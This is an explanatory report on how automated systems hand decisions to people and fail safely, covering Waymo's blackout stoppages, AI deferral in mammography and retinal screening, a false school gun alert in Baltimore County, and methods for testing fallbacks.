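At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

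Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the operators. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised two other possibilities, that the cars rejected the advice they received or that Waymo handled the queue of requests badly. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car in the middle of a line would not have freed it.

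Waymo's later account supports the explanation that requests came in faster than staff could answer them, though it does not show whether a better queue would have helped. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete, because the software also let cars wait at junctions for an answer. Smith says a car is arguably a Level 3 system if it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, since it depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

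Cummings called the event "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo described it as a novel challenge and told the commission that it raised no safety issues requiring new rules. The scale may well have been new to Waymo, but a citywide power cut was easy to foresee, and the company should have been able to work out in advance how many cars would send the same request at once.

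A small team of remote operators can usually serve a large fleet because one car's need for help has little to do with another's. A blackout is a common-cause failure for remote assistance because hundreds of cars can meet the same problem at once and compete for the same operators.

### How a queue gets out of control

This can happen suddenly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars shares 70 operators, each answer takes 30 seconds, and a car that asks for help stands still until it gets an answer. Together, the operators can give 140 answers a minute.

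Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and its operators can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request for every 30 minutes of driving, the operators receive about 33 requests a minute, or about a quarter of what they can handle. If each car sends one for every three minutes of driving, the cars would send up to 333 requests a minute, far more than the operators can answer. Each car then gets an answer only once every 1,000/140 = 7.1 minutes, so it drives for three minutes and stands still for the other 4.1, or 58% of the time.

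Once the operators are fully occupied, the general formula is:

share of time stopped = 1 − (T × C) / N

T is the driving time between requests in minutes, C is the number of answers the operators can give per minute, and N is the number of cars.

| One request per | Operators' capacity in use | Stop per request | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of driving | 23% | 0.5 min | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 0.5 min | 5% |
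| 3 minutes | 100% | 4.1 min | 58% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 6.1 min | 86% |

The operators reach their limit at about one request every 6.6 minutes. Just below that rate, the cars still spend less than a tenth of their time stopped, so the service can look healthy until shortly before it fails. If the rate jumped from one request every 30 minutes to one every three, half the fleet would be stopped within about six minutes.

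The calculation assumes evenly spaced requests, so it leaves out the short queues that form by chance even when operators have time to spare. It also assumes that every car needs its answer, whereas Waymo's cars often resolve their questions while waiting. Finally, it ignores traffic jams. With the rate back to normal, the operators in the example would clear the backlog in under five minutes, but on a real street the cars at the back could not move until those in front did. Nobody outside Waymo can apply the formula to the San Francisco blackout, because the company has not published its request rate.

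### Keeping the queue short

Halving the number of questions in the example, to one every six minutes, would reduce the share of time a car is stopped from 58% to 16%. Doubling the staff would have the same effect, but asking fewer questions costs less. Waymo reduced questions by creating a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there can treat a dark traffic signal as expected and ask for confirmation less often.

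Removing a confirmation also removes a safety check. Waymo said that its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. If the crossings were independent, the incident rate would be below about one in 2,300 with 95% confidence. But agents had confirmed some of the crossings, so this figure does not measure how well the cars would do alone. Before removing the confirmation, a developer can test that by comparing the cars' intended actions with the agents' answers.

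Halving the time per answer to 15 seconds would also cut the time stopped to 16%, but it would probably increase mistakes like the one in Austin.

Priority rules can direct help to where a delay does the most harm, though they do not shorten the total wait. At the peak in the example, about 510 cars are waiting for a free operator. Suppose 50 of them are blocking ambulances or fire engines. If operators take requests in order of arrival, each car waits almost four minutes, but if they take the urgent ones first, all 50 get an answer within a minute. The system needs a map of which car is blocking which, because the car at the front of a line has to move first. Waymo said at the city's hearing that it had created a form of triage, but gave no details.

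Extra staff help only if they can start within minutes. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. It has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. Zoox's letter says the company monitors how busy its operators are and can call in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the fleet early is probably the most reliable of these measures, because it does not depend on finding trained people during an emergency. The withdrawn cars still need somewhere to go, and may need help on the way.

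Where a car waits matters as much as how long it waits. Aurora requires that a truck's safety not depend on getting an answer, so a truck that gets none carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A robotaxi could stop before a junction instead of inside it, or pull over if no answer arrives within a set time. In a traffic jam, a car may have nowhere suitable to wait nearby, which is another reason to act before the queue grows.

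San Francisco's emergency and fire departments also asked Waymo to link their "avoid the area" notices to its software. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative could not commit to this. He said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not give numbers.

### Rules for remote operators

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, required companies to have, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call during the blackout was more than 100 times as long as that limit. The limit covers only calls from first responders, so a company could meet it while its robotaxis still waited several minutes for an answer to their requests.

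California's Public Utilities Commission had already defined a reportable "stoppage event" in 2024 as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot continue without outside help. Waymo first claimed that its figures for the blackout were confidential, then released them voluntarily but reserved the right to keep later figures confidential. According to Zoox, the state also requires training for remote staff. Zoox operates under a federal exemption from NHTSA that expressly permits remote guidance, subject to training and reporting conditions.

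According to Markey's report, remote operations have no federal standards. In a letter, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices, but accepted that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. He also announced a bill on operators' location and qualifications, transmission delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A limit on transmission delay would do little for a car waiting in a queue for an operator. The blackout suggests that companies should also have to report how long cars wait for a human answer, and to show that they can cope when all the cars in a district request help at once.

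## Referring images to a person in medicine and security

Unlike a robotaxi blocking a junction, which needs an answer within seconds, a screening mammogram can usually wait until the next day. When there is time, a model can decide on the images it handles well and leave the others to a person, an approach researchers call deferral. The person can study the original image, but each referral takes up working time, the person also makes mistakes, and the answer still has to reach whoever acts on it.

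### When a referral is worth its cost

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) when a machine should decline to answer. Chow's rule is to refer an image when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, the rule is:

refer if 1 − p > c

Here p is the probability that the model's top-scoring answer is right. If an X-ray tool's scores match real frequencies, a collapsed lung reported with a score of 0.93 has a 7% chance of being wrong. The tool should refer the image to a person if the burden of a review is less than 7% of the harm from an error. An overconfident model refers too few images because its scores are too high.

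Some errors are worse than others. Suppose missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as having a person review a scan. If a model estimates a 3% chance of cancer, calling the scan healthy would be right 97% of the time, but on average it would be three times as bad as a review, so the model should refer the scan.

In this simple form, Chow's rule treats the reviewer as if they never made a mistake. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel corrected this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which described a method called learning to defer. It also counts the person's own error rate:

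refer if m(x) > r(x) + c

For image x, m(x) is the model's chance of error, r(x) is the reader's, and c is again the cost of the review. Take a group of images on which the model is wrong 8% of the time and the reader 5%:

| Cost of a review, in percentage points of error | Chow's rule | Counting the reader's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 > 2, refer | 8 > 5 + 2, refer |
| 4 | 8 > 4, refer | 8 < 5 + 4, do not refer |

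At a cost of four points, the review would remove three errors per 100 images and use up time worth four.

In learning to defer, developers can train the model and the referral rule together, so that the model specializes in images that people find hard. Training needs examples of readers' decisions, but a hospital's readers change over time. The burden of an extra referral also changes, and is greater when the radiologists already have a backlog.

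The rule compares the model's and the reader's error rates on the same kind of image, and average rates can be misleading. If an image is so blurred that the model and the reader would each be wrong 30% of the time, referring it gains nothing, and taking a new photograph would help more.

### CoDoC

Most hospitals buy a finished model and cannot retrain it. CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, adds a referral rule to such a model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (2023).

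CoDoC learns from the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It never processes the image. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more often right, and it refers a new case to a clinician if the score falls in a range where the clinician does better. For example, it might let the model decide cases that score below 0.1 or above 0.9 and refer the rest to a clinician.

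In tests on existing records, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with a British breast-screening service in which two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In the tuberculosis tests, it cut false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial models, but not with the other two.

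The tests used opinions that clinicians had already recorded, so they could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the referred cases. Those cases contain more disease and more ambiguity than a normal workload, and both could change how clinicians read them. The learned score ranges may also not work at another hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of a Google mammography model at 12 British sites, where it did not affect care. The data there differed enough from the earlier data that the model's threshold had to be recalibrated.

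Other groups have since built similar systems. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* presents one that grades liver scarring and chooses between the model's answer and a radiologist's. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. The system cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74 to 92%.

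### Refusing to judge poor images

A model can also return no judgement when the image quality is too poor. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor looking at them. It reports that the patient should see a specialist, that the patient should be retested in 12 months, or that the images are not good enough to assess.

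*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorisation, which involved 900 people at ten primary-care sites. When the software rejected an image, the operator took another, and could widen the patient's pupils with eye drops if that did not help. The system gave a diagnosis to 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people for whom the researchers had a reference diagnosis. It found 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

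These two accuracy figures leave out the 33 people whose images the system could not assess. A system can raise its measured accuracy by rejecting more of the difficult images, so the figures mean little without the rejection rate. A patient with no result should get an eye examination, just like a patient with a positive result.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined the use of Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images the clinics submitted. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, so many pictures came out dim or blurred. Nurses complained that the system rejected photographs they could read themselves.

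Under the study's rules, a patient with an unreadable image had to see an eye specialist at another hospital. Many patients had to make a long trip and lose a day's pay, often when their eyes were healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The software was working as its designers intended, since a model that grades images too dark to read will miss disease. But the designers had set the standard for image quality without considering the rooms where nurses would take the pictures or how a rejected image would affect the patient.

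Google's team later changed the rule so that an eye specialist first reviewed the rejected image and the patient's records, and could then decide whether the trip was necessary. This is deferral in the usual sense, because the specialist sees the image before the patient has to travel. In a larger Thai study, published by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in 2022, retina specialists checked the system's results during the screening. Of 7,651 patients at nine sites, 31.5% still received a referral for eye disease, poor eyesight or an unreadable image.

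### Germany's safety net

The largest test of deferral in everyday medicine is PRAIM, a German study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. Normally two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, where they can decide to recall the woman for more tests.

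The software, from the company Vara, sorted examinations into three groups. It tagged more than half as normal, classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction about the rest. The radiologist first read a highly suspicious examination without any hint from the software. If the radiologist called it normal, an alert that Vara calls the safety net marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

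In 260,739 examinations, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The safety net had these results:

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software classes the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist calls it normal, so the alert appears | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changes the decision | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalls the woman | 541 | 50% |
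| Doctors find cancer | 204 | 38% |

In this group, 14.5% of recalls found cancer, and recalls that followed an accepted alert were more than twice as likely to do so. The alerts were also rare enough for radiologists to have time to review them carefully. They spent a median of 99 seconds on the safety-net examinations, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because an alert counts as accepted when one radiologist changes a decision, and in some cases the other radiologist might have caught the cancer anyway. No one yet knows what happened to the women in the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the alert. If 5% of them had cancer, that would be 58 more missed cases. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many did.

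After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. The 204 cancers correspond to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the difference in detection.

The finding on recalls calls for some caution because it depends heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software, so women did not enter the two groups at random. Some radiologists used it for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their old program for the difficult ones. Without adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers corrected for the choice of program with a method they had first tested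 in simulations, and several further checks gave similar results. The count of accepted alerts does not depend on this correction. Vara employees were among the paper's authors.

Much of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore have led to treatment the women did not need.

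The safety net's results depend on the model and on how it interrupts the radiologist. A less accurate model would have raised fewer useful alerts, and a different display might have persuaded radiologists more often, or too often. To separate the two effects, a study would have to test the same model with two displays, such as one that marks suspicious areas from the start and one that waits for the radiologist's decision.

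### Sweden's randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination.

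Radiologists therefore read every image in MASAI, and the model determined how much human attention each one received. The model also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The German safety net withheld such support until radiologists had made their own decisions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early safety analysis of 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the later analysis, detection was 29% higher with the software, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0, while the reading workload fell by 44%.

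Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, are better evidence of whether screening misses less than the detection rate, which can include cancers that would never have caused harm. In the final analysis by Gommers and colleagues (2026), interval cancers were 12% less common in the group with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial showed that the software did not make interval cancers much more common, but did not show that it prevented any.

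Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Most of that rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, detecting 6.4 cancers per 1,000 would still have given a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. So the sensitivity figure is open to the same doubt about harmless cancers as the detection rate.

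MASAI is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works with one reader instead of two for most women, but it does not show which part of the arrangement is responsible. The software changed the number of readers, gave them a rating of how suspicious each examination was, and marked suspicious areas. A third group, with two readers for everyone plus the software's marks, would have shown how much the referral rule contributed and whether reducing the readers' work caused any cancers to be missed.

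A model update can change the effect of such a rule even if the rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions*, a Norwegian study, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the update would therefore halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees, from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of those would get a single reader with either version.

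### When the reader follows the model

Deferral depends on the person being able to correct the model. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes that correction less likely.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. The radiologists chose the correct grade this often:

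| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a clinic than in the experiment, because no patient depended on the experiment's answers and a wrong grade does not always change what happens to a patient. But the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later images, and a more reliable system would probably make radiologists more complacent.

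In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI help. When the software marked a bulge in a blood vessel where there was none, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without help to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the least experienced readers were again the most easily misled.

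This affects the referral rule because r(x) is the reader's error rate under actual working conditions. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 8% of images and an independent reader on 5%. Suppose the reader now sees the model's answer, follows 60% of its mistakes, and errs on 2% of the other images. The reader's error rate becomes 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.02, or 6.6%. Referral now lowers the error rate by only 1.4 points, so it is no longer worthwhile if a review must lower it by more than two.

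The way a hospital displays and stores AI results can affect how often wrong results mislead radiologists. In a pilot study, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) showed six radiologists chest X-rays with deliberately wrong AI results. Without AI, the radiologists missed about 3% of the abnormal X-rays. When the AI wrongly labelled an X-ray normal, they missed 33%. That fell to 27% if they believed that the hospital would not keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and to 21% if the AI outlined the regions it classified as suspicious, which was still seven times the rate without AI.

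Having the reader decide first, as the German safety net does, is probably a stronger protection. Radiologists there rejected just over half of the alerts, so they did not follow the software automatically. But deciding first protects only against accepting alerts too readily. The tag "normal" was visible before the radiologist opened the examination, which encourages a quick look.

In PRAIM's raw figures, among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 when at least one of them used the software and 23 per 100,000 when neither did. The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss cancers, but the difference is based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and it could also come from how radiologists chose which program to use. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may prevent needless recalls through automation bias. The same bias would also make radiologists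 overlook the few cancers that the software wrongly tagged as normal. A follow-up of interval cancers among women whose examinations were tagged normal could test for that.

### Baltimore County, 20 October 2025

Security systems also refer camera images to people, but the reviewers have less time than in medicine, and their decisions can lead to an armed response. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from the company Omnilert to search camera images for guns. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that images scoring above a threshold go to Omnilert's staff, who pass credible ones to the school district. District safety officials then decide whether to involve the police.

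Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That agrees with Chow's rule, since checking a picture takes little effort and a missed gun could lead to a shooting. It means, though, that nearly every alert is false. The district has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to a report by the state's inspector general for education that The Banner covered. A lawyer suing the district puts the number at 12 false alarms a day. Across the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, that would be one false alarm per camera about every two years, and improving the software is unlikely to bring that rate to zero.

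That evening, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. The software flagged him with 90% confidence, according to the students' legal complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and passed it on. The dispatch time below also comes from the complaint, and the rest comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

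| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison officer review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

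Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon.

The district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, overruling both the software and Omnilert's staff. The failure came afterwards. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only a few of them were supposed to decide anything, and the district sent it to the other school staff "for awareness purposes". All fifteen now had a picture of an apparent gunman, and the cancellation could prevent harm only if every one of them noticed it.

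The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image on her phone. The inspector general found that zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she had tried to reach the safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation. On either account, police received a call reporting an armed person, based on an alert that had already been cancelled.

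No later step caught the mistake. The school's police officer and the precinct acted on the principal's message, although colleagues in the same police department had received the alert and one had helped cancel it. The complaint also claims that the officers had the picture but did not study it before drawing their guns. The inspector general pointed out, in the report described in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that the district loses control of the alert once the police are involved.

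The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. Sending alerts to fewer people is the most useful of these changes, because someone who never receives a false alert can't act on it. Training is less useful because people have to remember a procedure when they believe a student has a gun, and the district could not show investigators attendance records for its earlier training.

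The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and several officials on 17 November 2026. They want a court to bar the software until the district has better procedures. Omnilert apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but its system could not enforce this once someone had taken a screenshot.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, that dispatchers have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call came from an AI alert. At Kenwood, the alert had been cancelled about 15 minutes before police sent the officers, so a dispatcher who checked would have seen the cancellation immediately. The committee also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.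 That could delay the police if the reviewers had wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun, so the rule should cover only calls that rely on the camera image. A teacher who sees a gun in the corridor should still be able to call the police directly.

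## Testing failure handling before release

A test of Baltimore County's alert reviewers alone would have found nothing wrong, because the failure came after they had cancelled the alert. Developers therefore have to test each link of the chain and also the handovers between links. They have five main methods:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Whether the system responds to a chosen fault | How often that fault occurs |
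| Replay of recordings | Whether new software detects an old failure | What happens once the car acts differently |
| Simulation | How thousands of complete scenarios end | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Closed-track trials | Real braking, sensor data and delays | Rare situations and dense traffic |
| Exercises with operators | Whether people respond correctly and in time | Their performance on a routine day, unless the workload is realistic |

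### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt data or disable a component to see how the rest of the system responds. They run a scenario without a fault, then repeat it with, for example, the front camera frozen for half a second. They record when the monitor raises an alarm, which fallback starts and whether the car hits anything. A frozen camera is a useful test because it keeps sending the same image, so a timer that checks for missing data won't detect the fault.

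An inserted fault tests only the links that come after it, so a blurred camera image tests the whole chain. Nascimento and colleagues inserted their errors after the perception module, so their experiment tested the car's planning and control but could not have tested a monitor that checks camera images.

Testers cannot try every fault, since even 20 kinds of fault, at five strengths and ten starting times in 100 scenarios, require 100,000 runs. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) narrowed the search for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The researchers first listed the situations in which a particular command would be dangerous, based on the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and the relative speed of the two vehicles. They then corrupted data from the vision module, radar or car's own sensors only when one of those situations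 arose. This method finds dangerous cases faster than injecting faults at random, but it can miss hazards that the analysts did not think of.

Most fault-injection tools cover a single type of sensor, or at most cameras and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* presents an open-source toolkit that also covers radar. The wider coverage is useful for testing a backup channel, because rain can degrade several sensors at once, and tests that damage one sensor at a time make the backup look better than it is.

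### Sensor faults in Baidu's Apollo

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected faults into Apollo, whose perception software fuses camera and lidar data. The researchers' tool, FADE, is a fuzzer, a program that keeps varying its inputs in search of failures. It varies the details of each sensor fault and counts the safety violations that the fault causes. The researchers compared some of FADE's faults with similar image and lidar corruptions from an existing benchmark. The table gives the average number of violations, with the range in brackets where Apollo failed often:

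| Sensor | Benchmark corruption | Violations | FADE's fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Darkness | 0.4 | Change in lens brightness | 0.5 |
| Lidar | Random noise | 41.1 (30–47) | Line fault | 51 (47–57) |
| Both | Fog | 0.3 | Mist | 0.2 |
| Both | Rain | 25.8 (15–35) | Rain on lens and lidar | 38.7 (36–41) |

Apollo handled the camera faults in this comparison well and the lidar faults badly, which suggests that its fusion software depends heavily on lidar. If so, the camera is a poor backup for the lidar. The way engineers model a fault also affects the test results, since FADE's version of rain caused 50% more violations than the benchmark's.

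FADE searches for the worst versions of a fault, and it found more violations with this guided search than without it, so these counts are not failure rates. The study shows that a lidar fault can make Apollo drive dangerously, but estimating the risk on the road would also require data on how often lidars develop such faults.

### Replay, simulation and the test track

Replay feeds recorded sensor data into the current software. The images contain real glare and dirt, so replay is a good way to check whether a new monitor would have caught an old failure, and how early. But the recorded images don't change in response to what the new software does. If it brakes two seconds earlier than the old software did, every later image shows the road from a place the car would not yet have reached. Recordings of known failures also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

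In a simulator, the scene changes with the car's actions, so engineers can test a fallback from start to finish. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that simulation depends on how faithful its models are, and that physical tests cover a limited range of scenarios and a limited time. Engineers can use track trials to check the simulator. If a simulated car stops from 20 metres a second in 33 metres and the real one takes 38, they should correct the simulator before relying on its results for emergency stops.

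Track trials are slow. A team that needs 15 minutes to reset a scenario can do about 30 runs in a working day. The obstacles are also artificial, and a foam dummy may be easier or harder for a network to recognise than a real person.

### Exercises with people

People are much better at finding failures they expect. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. An exercise with ten failures an hour is therefore a poor test of an operator who normally sees one a month. Realistic exercises take longer, because at a rate of one in 100, an operator has to review 5,000 images to encounter 50 failures.

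Airports test screeners while they work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A remote-assistance company could similarly mix recorded scenes into its operators' queue, and a hospital could add old scans with known diagnoses. Responses to these tests must not reach a real car or a patient's file.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster the second time they have to take over from the car, so a carmaker testing how people handle a first, unexpected takeover gets only one result per person.

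Exercises should also cover workload and handovers. A company could send its 70 remote operators 333 simulated requests a minute, as in the blackout example, and see how long the cars wait. A school district could send out an alert, cancel it and see whether anyone still calls the police. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention protects little when operators lack information, time or authority. An exercise can also test authority, for instance by checking whether the manager on duty can suspend the service without first calling someone else.

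Remote staff have less guidance than people in the car. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* covers the training of test drivers who sit in the vehicle. It leaves out remote test drivers because too little was known about remote testing when SAE wrote the guidance.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time the car needs it. The chance that it works in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

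(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With a higher failure rate, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the fallback fails at most once per 1,000 times the car needs it. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

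Demands may be too rare on the road to provide these trials. If a car needs its fallback once every 10,000 miles, 3,000 demands would take 30 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need more than eight years. Developers therefore have to create most demands themselves, and the formula holds only if the created demands resemble real ones. An engineer who triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button on a dry track tests the brakes, but a real demand may come in fog, when the perception module is already giving wrong positions.

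The trials must also be independent. A developer could reach 3,000 simulated runs by testing 30 scenarios with 100 variations of speed and lighting in each. If the variations make little difference to the result, the developer has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

### What a software change does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean trials apply only to the software version the developer tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise argues that nobody should presume evidence is still valid after a material change. To reuse old trials, the developer has to show which situations the change cannot affect.

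Suppose one demand in ten occurs in rain, and an update changes only how the system behaves in rain. The 2,700 dry trials still count, but the 300 rain trials don't. The developer runs 100 new rain trials without a failure, so the failure rate in rain could still be as high as 3%. Since rain accounts for a tenth of demands, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is now:

0.1 × 3/100 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000

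The update has tripled the bound even though no trial failed. Another 200 clean rain trials would bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

This saving is justified only if the update leaves dry-weather behaviour unchanged. That may be easy to show for a change to the wiper controls, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any image, so the developer may have to repeat all 3,000 trials. Terrosi and colleagues' experiment illustrates this risk, since the better-trained network made the combination of car and monitor less safe. A developer that releases software every month will want to automate most of the trials, which favours simulation and replay over track tests.

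### What the main standards ask

The standards differ mainly in the kind of failure they cover:

| Document | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | A broken camera cable |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a malfunction, and foreseeable misuse | A working camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun |
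| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Training data with too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | No evidence that a car can recognise a flooded road |
| EASA's guidance | Machine learning in aviation | A landing camera used outside the conditions it was trained for |

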